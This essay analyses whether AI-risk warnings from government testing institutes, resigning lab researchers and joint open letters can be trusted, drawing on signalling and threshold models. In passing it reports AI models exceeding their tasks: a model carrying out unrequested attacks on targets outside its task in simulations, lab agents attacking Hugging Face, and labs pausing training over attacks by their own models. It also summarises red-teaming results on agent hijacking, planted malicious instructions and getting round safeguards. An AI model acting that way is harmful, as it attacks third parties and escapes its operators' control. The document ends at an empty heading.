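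Chris Fall, an energy official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

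CAISI's budget is weaker evidence of political pressure. It was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI was therefore already poorly funded under Biden, and OSTP director Kratsios told Congress that it could use more money.

### Findings that the government did not publish

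The earliest reported case of a withheld finding predates Trump's second term. In October 2024, researchers attacked several AI systems in an exercise that NIST helped organise at a security conference. Wired later reported that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as leaking personal data. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

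If the sources are right, Biden's officials withheld a study to avoid offending the incoming administration, without being asked to. The new administration might not have objected, since its AI plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of testing. A former NIST employee also said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under Biden. All the sources are anonymous, and the study did not concern catastrophic risk.

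In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order on testing, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had also instructed CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. CAISI was still not publishing them in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

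Security is a good reason for some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help someone use it to do the same, and by June the strongest models were capable of serious cyberattacks. It is a weaker reason for withholding the rules for testing. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

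The halt also makes CAISI's silence about a new model uninformative, because CAISI would now publish nothing even if its testers found something alarming. Before June, silence was slight evidence that they had not.

Secrecy can also conceal exaggeration. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier but to have had little influence on the decision. Without a published assessment, nobody outside government could judge whether the danger justified the ban or whether officials were pursuing their quarrel with the company.

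In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials there to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff.

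### A narrower agenda and an altered result

Officials have reportedly withheld or delayed findings about AI risk, but nobody appears to have documented an official making CAISI or UK AISI soften a finding or change a test result. The new mandates and the instructions to partner researchers did change which questions scientists worked on.

American intelligence offers an example of political pressure on analysts' findings. In early 2025 analysts concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the gang Tren de Aragua, which undercut the White House's legal case for deporting migrants. *Gabbard aide pressed analyst to redo intel on Venezuela gang* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025) reports that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, then told Michael Collins, a senior analyst, to "rethink" the assessment. An official who defended the request said the aide was only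 asking the analysts to consider migration under Biden. The analysts looked again and reached the same conclusion. Gabbard dismissed Collins the following month, and her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

Journalists could report this because there was an email, along with an original and a second assessment to compare. If a director never starts a study of whether models can escape human control, there is nothing to leak. The lack of documented alterations at CAISI is therefore only mildly reassuring, because a government that wanted less bad news about AI could get it in easier and less visible ways.

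A narrower agenda can also be legitimate. Voters elect governments to set priorities, and a scientist told to study cyberattacks instead of loss of control may disagree with the choice but has not said anything untrue by following it. The public is misled, however, if it assumes that the institute looked for loss-of-control risks and found none.

### The British institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on the most serious risks, including cyberattacks and the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He called the change a logical next step that would also help the economy grow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the loss of work on bias. The new remit was, if anything, more favourable to work on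 catastrophic risk than the old one, though.

UK AISI's later publications support this. In April 2025 it released a set of tests to measure whether AI agents could copy themselves without human help. That December, it said in its report on AI trends that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their leading models in mid-2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

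In September 2026 UK AISI published a more serious finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TNW reported that, in simulations, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had switched off some of Astra's safeguards for the test. The publication suggests that the institute does not flatter companies to keep its access.

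The finding is weaker evidence about pressure from ministers, because it supported the British government's decision to make security the institute's purpose, even though it was unwelcome to OpenAI, an American company. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, for example that an AI system it had just bought for the health service was easy to hijack. UK AISI is part of a government department, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her advisory role gives the institute influence but could also make a public disagreement with the prime minister awkward.

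Both institutes depend on companies' goodwill. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave British testers models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring systems. Anthropic gave CAISI unreleased models and documentation of known weaknesses, according to teiss' *What we know about US stress tests*. No law obliges either company to continue. There is little sign so far that this dependence has made the testers timid. In 2025 CAISI's researchers found an attack that took over another user's ChatGPT agent half the time, and OpenAI made the result public. OpenAI has also lobbied for CAISI to receive more money and responsibility, though a company may prefer voluntary testing by a familiar institute to oversight by an unfamiliar regulator.

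### Reasons to overstate a danger

A government institute may also gain by making AI look more dangerous. The day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. He thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. Staff who want that budget have a reason to emphasise frightening results, much as staff at safety nonprofits do.

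The political reward for harsh findings is clearest when the models are Chinese. In autumn 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

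Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, accused CAISI of demonising DeepSeek. He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor and no sign that the models sent users' data to China. His objection is stronger against Lutnick's conclusion than against CAISI's measurements. A model that anyone can trick into answering harmful requests is poorly protected, but that does not make it a Chinese spying tool. CAISI had not claimed to find a backdoor, and anyone who doubts its figures can download the models and try similar tests.

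Later assessments are harder to defend this way. CAISI also assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, but it has revealed little about how it evaluates models, according to NDTV. The demand for harsh verdicts has also grown. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned against using regulation to protect American companies from foreign competition.

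There is no evidence that CAISI inflated figures about Chinese models or softened figures about American ones. But even accurate numbers can give a slanted picture, depending on what is compared. A reader who sees only how much worse DeepSeek did may conclude that the American models are safe, although they also complied with some malicious requests.

### What climate scientists reported

Surveys can detect pressure that was never put in writing. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, sent questionnaires to more than 1,600 climate scientists at seven US federal agencies. Only 279 replied. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 46 percent said they had experienced or perceived pressure to remove terms such as "climate change" from documents, and 43 percent said the same of edits that changed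 the meaning of scientific findings.

Reports of perceived interference may count one incident several times, because ten scientists may all have heard about the same edit. When asked about their own experience, 150 respondents reported at least one incident of interference in the previous five years. Scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, but even if no one who ignored the questionnaire had experienced interference, 150 would still be about 9 percent of those who received it.

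Documents support the survey's findings. In 2005 the press published drafts of government climate reports in which a White House official, Philip Cooney, had added doubts about the science. NASA's inspector general later found that the agency's press office had played down or misrepresented climate research between 2004 and early 2006.

A similar survey of CAISI and UK AISI staff would be easy to write but hard to keep anonymous, because CAISI is so small that an employee's speciality might identify them. An outside body could combine CAISI's answers with those of other NIST scientists who work on AI. The survey should ask about projects that staff never proposed as well as about edits. When the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed federal scientists again in 2018, roughly a fifth of respondents said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase "climate change", even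 though no one had ordered them to. The response rate was only about 7 percent, so that share may not hold for all federal scientists.

### Rules that could protect findings

Congress is considering a bill that would make CAISI permanent by law and give it $20 million a year. Transformer argues that this would help protect it from a hostile administration. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but officials could still silence it if they controlled what it published.

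A publication rule would address that. It could require CAISI to release a summary of each finished assessment within, say, 60 days, unless a named official explained to Congress in writing why it was withheld. Dangerous details could go into a classified annex. Five Democratic senators asked for an answer in that form in August, when they wrote to the administration about its restrictions on AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

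The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures on dates announced in advance, a rule that helps unwelcome results reach the public. In August 2025, Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures had been rigged. He dismissed her despite her four-year term, but the figures were already public.

An independent board could add some protection for the scientists. Its members would need fixed terms and the right to see every assessment, including those that officials refused to clear. They could publish how many finished reports were awaiting clearance and for how long, which would reveal a backlog without disclosing anything useful to an attacker. The board should also see which tests staff proposed and managers turned down, since a publication rule does not help when a study is blocked before it starts.

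## Resigning in order to speak as a sign of sincerity

A researcher who can't say what she thinks while working for a lab or a government institute can resign in order to speak. She no longer answers to her manager after she leaves, but her contract may still restrict what she can say. Resigning may also persuade listeners that she is sincere, because she gave something up to speak. How much it should persuade them depends on what she lost and what she gained in return.

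### Spence's costly signal

In the early 1970s the economist Michael Spence studied how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $100,000. An able student would do the coursework for as little as $60,000, while a weaker student would want at least $150,000. Only the able student enrols, so employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability even if she learned nothing from the course. If the course became so easy that both enrolled, employers could no longer use the degree to distinguish between them.

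Resignation can work in the same way. Say that leaving a lab costs a researcher c in lost shares and pay, and brings her fame or new work worth b. A sincere believer in the danger also gains v, which is what it is worth to her to speak freely or to stop helping to build something she fears. An opportunist, who wants only money and attention, leaves if b is greater than c. The believer leaves if b + v is greater than c. Resignation therefore separates them only when

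b < c < b + v.

In the table, v is always $3 million.

| Researcher | c | b | Opportunist's net gain from leaving | Believer's net gain from leaving | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with a moderate stake | $2m | $0.5m | −$1.5m | +$1.5m | Believer only |
| Retiree | about 0 | $0.5m | +$0.5m | +$3.5m | Both |
| Employee with a very large stake | $5m | $0.5m | −$4.5m | −$1.5m | Neither |
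| Employee who expects to become famous | $2m | $2.5m | +$0.5m | +$3.5m | Both |

(All amounts are invented.)

The departure of the employee with the moderate stake is some evidence that she is sincere, but the retiree's departure is none. The employee with the very large stake stays even if she is frightened, so a lab that pays its staff enough can keep them whatever they believe.

Real people value money and principle differently, so resignation never perfectly separates the sincere from the insincere. Suppose half of the staff who say they fear AI are sincere, and that 10 percent of the sincere and 1 percent of the insincere resign in protest. A resignation should then raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the speaker is sincere from 50 percent to 91 percent. Staying should lower it only to 48 percent, because most sincere people stay too.

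People often ask why those who fear extinction go on building AI. Coxon raised the question himself in the thread announcing his resignation. In the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he answers that many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else would act responsibly. Given the figures above, staying at a lab is very weak evidence that someone's stated fear is insincere.

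The model also leaves out people who quit for other reasons. A researcher who is exhausted or has fallen out with her manager also gains from leaving, and may give a nobler reason in her farewell post. So giving up a lot to resign shows that she had a strong reason besides money and fame, but it may not be the one she states.

### Five departures

| Who left | Gave up or risked | Gained or kept | Claimed |
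|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (Google, May 2023) | Salary, at an age when many people retire | Worldwide attention, on top of existing fame | AI may soon outthink people and escape their control |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, April 2024) | Risked vested shares worth about $2 million | Kept the shares in the end, and founded a nonprofit | OpenAI would not handle human-level AI responsibly |
| Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, February 2026) | Post as a team leader (no public figure) | Attention, and time to study poetry | The world is in peril from several linked crises |
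| Zoë Hitzig (OpenAI, February 2026) | Research post (no public figure) | An essay in the New York Times | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users |
| Jacob Coxon (Anthropic, 8 September 2026) | All his Anthropic shares (no public figure) | Over 115 million views, and kept his OpenAI shares | Labs are racing toward AI that could kill everyone |

Hinton closely resembles the retiree in the model. He was 75, and Google had bought his small company for $44 million ten years earlier. He said he had left so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also told an interviewer that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. An opportunist in his position might have left as well, so the resignation alone is weak evidence of his sincerity. But it removed an employer's power to punish him for speaking, which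 makes his later statements easier to take at face value. He also told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, which people who are only protecting a reputation seldom say.

Kokotajlo's case is stronger because, besides quitting, he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have secured his vested shares but banned him from criticizing the company for life. In a LessWrong discussion started by a user called simeon_c, he estimated that the shares he was giving up made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and he confirmed that this meant losing $85 for every $15 they had left.

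Someone who was merely tired of the job would have signed, because refusing was worth losing the money only to a person who thought he might want to criticise the company. Kokotajlo does not seem to have planned a career as a critic, since he wrote in the same discussion that he was not sure what he wanted to say yet, was "a bit scared of media attention", and did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

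He kept the shares because OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. 80,000 Hours therefore introduced him to its podcast listeners as someone who had risked giving up millions of dollars. The relevant evidence of his sincerity is the loss he expected when he decided. Even if he saw only a 50% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, he was accepting an expected loss of about $1 million.

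Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left two months too early to get any.

Nobody has published the value of the shares Coxon gave up. Tim Tully of the investment firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune (2026) that research scientists at a fairly mature start-up can get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. If Coxon had a grant of that size, it was in the range that separates believers from opportunists in the model, but the size of his grant is a guess.

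Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. The contrast is partly fair, but veterans lose their unvested shares when they leave, and those may be worth more than a newcomer's whole first grant. The size of the visible sacrifice also depends on company rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it was ending its own six-month wait for shares to begin vesting. A new recruit who left OpenAI in protest after four months could now keep some shares, and would look less self-sacrificing than Coxon even if she felt exactly as he did.

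Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Some critics claim that warnings advertise how powerful AI is. If so, they might raise OpenAI's value too. But Coxon also said that neither company was acting responsibly, criticized OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's, and wants a slowdown that would probably cost OpenAI's shareholders money.

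The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that he is leaving the industry. This may be his largest sacrifice, since at 27 he could be giving up decades of lab pay. But he has only begun to make it and could change his mind next year, so its value as a sign of sincerity depends on whether he stays away.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. This admission counts in favour of his honesty, since an accusation of misconduct would have made a better story. It also limits what his testimony adds. He can report what his colleagues say about the danger, but he can only predict whether Anthropic will behave recklessly, and he does so after four months at the company.

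Sharma and Hitzig are weaker examples of warnings about catastrophic risk, because neither left mainly over it. Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he wrote in his letter of "interconnected crises" that ranged from bioterrorism to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. He also wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic and now wanted to take a degree in poetry. Gizmodo quotes his complaint of constant pressure in the organisation "to set aside what matters most". He seems sincere, but none of this shows how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is.

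Hitzig objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that advertising based on a record of these conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Her resignation is some evidence that this concern was sincere, but it is not evidence about extinction. Several people left Google DeepMind over military contracts. Treating all these departures as signs of a high p(doom) would overstate how many insiders have quit over the risk of extinction.

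### Sincere and wrong

People sometimes make large sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Hardly anyone doubted that he meant it. In the model, v depends on what the researcher believes, so it is just as large if she is mistaken. Her resignation is therefore good evidence that she is sincere but little evidence that she is right, and the same would be true if she gave up a good job at a safety nonprofit to say that the danger is negligible.

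Sincerity still helps a listener, because it removes one reason to discount the warning. In the earlier dam example, a warning from an engineer who sells repairs persuaded the listener much less than the same warning from an engineer with no stake. A resignation that involves real sacrifice can make a speaker somewhat more like the second engineer. But her warning was useful because she could tell a sound dam from an unsafe one, and nobody has shown that AI researchers can make the equivalent judgment about superintelligence.

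Resigning also does not show how worried someone is. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent may find that intolerable and give up $2 million over it. If she then tells an interviewer that catastrophe is likely, she is raising an alarm in the sense used here, even though she left for sincere reasons. Listeners can check a dated prediction more easily than they can check how worried the speaker is. *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr that draws on the Wall Street Journal, quotes Coxon as saying that things could already have slipped out of control by the end of 2027. Because he said "could", he would not be proved wrong if that did not happen, but he would be more embarrassed than if he had given no date.

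### How fame and funding change the signal

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over by 2030, and about a million people visited the web page in the first few weeks. He could hardly have counted on such attention when he refused to sign. A researcher who resigns today has seen that attention and how far Coxon's post spread, so she can reasonably expect a larger b than Kokotajlo could. The same sacrifice is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of sincerity now.

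The change is probably modest, because most people who resign do not become famous. If one protester in 20 gains fame worth $5 million and the rest gain nothing, b averages $250,000, and a loss of $2 million still deters opportunists. It might not deter an opportunist who already has a large following or a book contract.

Donors can also lower the cost. simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work repay part of what Kokotajlo had lost, both to reward him and to encourage others to refuse such agreements. Partial repayment can lead believers to leave without attracting opportunists, provided it isn't too large. With b at $0.5 million and v at $3 million, a believer with $5 million at stake stays if she expects no repayment. If a donor would repay $2 million, her cost falls to $3 million and she leaves, while an opportunist with the same stake still stays. The opportunist leaves only if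 the donor would repay more than $4.5 million.

Approval from colleagues is also an incentive. One participant in the discussion argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major lab should probably be ruled out of leadership in AI safety. If that became the norm, a researcher who hoped to run a safety nonprofit would have a selfish reason to refuse to sign. Another participant proposed paying for a lawsuit against OpenAI instead. A victory would have let every former employee speak without giving up much, so refusing to sign would have been much weaker evidence of sincerity. This seems a good trade, since the public needs to hear what former employees know more than it needs proof that each of them is sincere.

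### Who is left

People who resign in protest are a small and unusual sample of a lab's staff. They may be the most worried, have enough savings to leave, or mind least about upsetting colleagues. Their average p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to what the staff as a whole believe.

Departures also change the group that remains. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried, and half of the worried ones leave. The worried share falls from 40 percent to 25 percent (20 of the remaining 80), although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who polled the lab before and after might conclude that its researchers had seen reassuring evidence. The economist Albert Hirschman made the related point in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's decline may leave first, and that these people would also have complained most effectively.

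Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, said that by his own count only about 16 people were left of the 30 or so who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most paid work). He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than acting together, though he could not speak for all of them. He also warned of groupthink among those who stayed, because the majority and the company's incentives shape which views count as reasonable. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate is crucial.

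Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superintelligence team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August. Researchers who move to a rival lab give up much less than those who leave the industry, so their resignations are weaker evidence of sincerity. If enough worried researchers make the same move, staff at the lab they join will sound more alarmed as a group and staff at the lab they left will sound calmer, even though no one's beliefs have changed.

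Whether a calmer lab is also less accurate depends on who was right about the danger. Goldman notes that Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, two prominent AI researchers, consider the threat to humanity overhyped. If they are right, the departures may have brought opinion at OpenAI closer to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that resignations have not emptied AI companies of worried researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, repeats Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. If worried people usually quit before reaching senior posts, Marks should have noticed the opposite. Few people had left his company over safety, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for "extreme caution" that month. Departures may have reduced the number of worried researchers in OpenAI's middle ranks without making its leaders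 any less worried.

Coxon urged other lab researchers to think about using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They can do this without resigning, and many presumably think they are more useful where they are. In the model, a believer who expects to make AI safer from inside loses that influence by leaving. If she values it at $2 million, her net gain of $1.5 million from leaving becomes a loss of $0.5 million, and she stays, as an opportunist would.

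OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its nonprofit board the day after Coxon announced his resignation. Christiano had worked at the company from 2017 to 2021. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reports that his new duties include a seat on the safety and security committee and a non-voting place on the commercial arm's board.

Christiano (2026) joined OpenAI's board despite estimating a 4 percent chance over the next year, and a 15 percent chance over the next three, that rapid AI progress leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He says in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that these figures express his own uncertainty and do not come from a precise model. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly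 if it "rises to the occasion".

Coxon and Christiano both feared losing control of AI, but they made opposite choices in the same week. They differ mainly about what one person can achieve inside a company. A seat on OpenAI's board attracts opportunists as well as believers, so Christiano's acceptance of one cannot show sincerity as Kokotajlo's refusal did. His statement on joining is better evidence, because he wrote that the company was not on track to make its product acceptably safe, and few new directors say that about their company.

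His presence could also reassure the public more than he intends. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify. If he resigns in protest, outsiders can at least compare his reasons with the risk he was willing to accept when he joined.

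## Joint letters and how a group's silence ends

Coxon gave up his job to warn about AI, but most worried researchers keep theirs. Speaking out is safer for them if their colleagues do it too, so each may wait for the others. The researchers in a lab can therefore stay quiet even when nearly all of them are worried.

### Hidden views

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's views under social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) defines a person's private preference as the position he would take in a secret ballot. What he says in public depends on how others will treat him and how much he minds betraying his own view. He ignores the effect on the outcome, because one voice rarely decides it. Joining a large opposition is less risky than joining a small one, so a slight rise in the opposition's visible size can bring in a few more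 people, who then make joining safer for others.

Kuran was explaining revolutions that had surprised nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

Preference falsification can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran wrote that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of an uprising. People can also misjudge one another when nobody is hiding anything. If members of a department never discuss p(doom), they may guess each other's figures badly. Each sceptic at a safety nonprofit may likewise think she is the only one.

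### How one person can keep nine others silent

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she does. The earlier model of warnings used a probability as the threshold, and that probability falls if the penalty for speaking shrinks as more colleagues speak. With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed disaster, a speaker in that model warns if she puts the risk above (1 + s)/10, where s is the immediate penalty for speaking. Suppose s is 2 for someone who speaks alone, and 2/(n + 1) for someone who speaks after n colleagues. She then needs to put the risk above 30 percent to speak first, but only above 15 percent to speak after three others. A researcher who puts it at 16 percent will speak only after three others have, so her threshold in Granovetter's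 sense is three.

Ten researchers might each have a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, then the one with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other nine stay silent.

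Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everyone ends up speaking only if, for every number L from 0 to one less than the group's size, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The altered group fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

Nobody in the altered group needs to have changed their mind about AI, since the second researcher may just have taken out a mortgage. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe one such crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two are almost identical. So a lab where one person has spoken may be about as worried as a lab where ten have. Granovetter also expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike, and the same is probably true of doctoral students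 and of lab staff with a lot of unvested shares.

Real groups are less fragile than this example. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members sometimes act before reaching their threshold, or fail to act after reaching it. A little randomness made the outcome depend less on small gaps between members' thresholds, since someone may speak early and restart the process. In a big lab where many people are worried, one missing speaker is therefore unlikely to explain a long silence.

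### What a joint letter changes

The organiser of a letter can overcome the gap by privately asking each of the ten researchers how many others would have to sign before they would, and publishing nothing until she has enough names. All ten then sign, even in the altered group, because each has nine co-signatories and nobody requires more than nine. On the figures above, each signatory needs to put the risk above only 12 percent, compared with 30 percent for speaking alone.

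A signature is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation that involves sacrifice, because the signatory risks so little. It may also be weaker evidence of what she believes, because an organiser can gain names by weakening the letter, and readers can then infer only what the least worried signatory was willing to accept.

Pacing the Frontier, a letter that lab employees published in July 2026, drew signatories with different views of the risk from AI. According to the comments in akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that carelessly slowing AI development could do more harm than good. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build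 things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal".

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the letter's drafting. The signatories ask for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, speak of "pacing" rather than a pause, and do not spell out the threat to human existence. Mowshowitz thinks the letter could not have said much more without losing important signatories. Nate Soares, whom he quotes, calls it "softpedaling" and suspects that the public will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous and says this was deliberate.

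If Soares is right, some signatories were mildly reticent as defined here, because they knew readers would underestimate how worried they were. This does not apply to those who added a frank comment under their own name.

### Three letters compared

| | Center for AI Safety statement | A Right to Warn | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 May 2023 | 4 June 2024 | 28 July 2026 |
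| Content | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | AI companies should let current and former staff voice concerns about risk | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Signatories | More than 350 | 13 | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 by 2 August |
| Most senior | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | No company leaders among those named | Anthropic's chief executive, chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |
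| Anonymous | None known | 6 | 267 at launch |

The Center for AI Safety's statement was a single sentence that was blunt about the danger but gave no probability, date or remedy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the short text was meant to help. Time contrasted the statement with a letter two months earlier that had asked for a six-month pause. Many critics had found that proposal implausible, and the most powerful people at the labs had not signed it. They could sign the new statement without promising to do anything. Extinction became a mainstream subject that year, but it is hard to say how much the statement contributed.

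*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) made specific demands of employers and attracted far fewer names. The signatories asked companies not to agree to or enforce any ban on criticizing them over risk, and to let staff go public with concerns until there was an adequate way to report them anonymously. The list of signatories suggests that current employees were more afraid than former ones. Of the five who still worked at a lab, all but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hid their names, compared with two of the eight who had left.

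The letter's effect on contracts is doubtful. OpenAI had dropped its standard ban on criticism the month before, and Google's British contracts still contained its lifetime clause in 2026.

Nanda also signed Pacing the Frontier, this time with 190 other Google employees. Signing was probably safer in 2026 because the leaders had signed too, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and it criticised no particular employer. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch both signed under their own names while they still worked at Google, and later objected publicly to the company's lifetime ban on criticism.

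Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of the 1,134 signatures at launch. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's rough calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. This ranking could mean that more worried people work at Anthropic, but it could also mean that people find it easier to sign a letter after their chief executive has.

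Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the head of a watchdog group who was struck by such strong consensus among bitter rivals. The request the rivals agreed on was modest. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated attacks by their own models, but those attacks would have been a reason to pause even without the letter.

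### What Hubinger and Marks said

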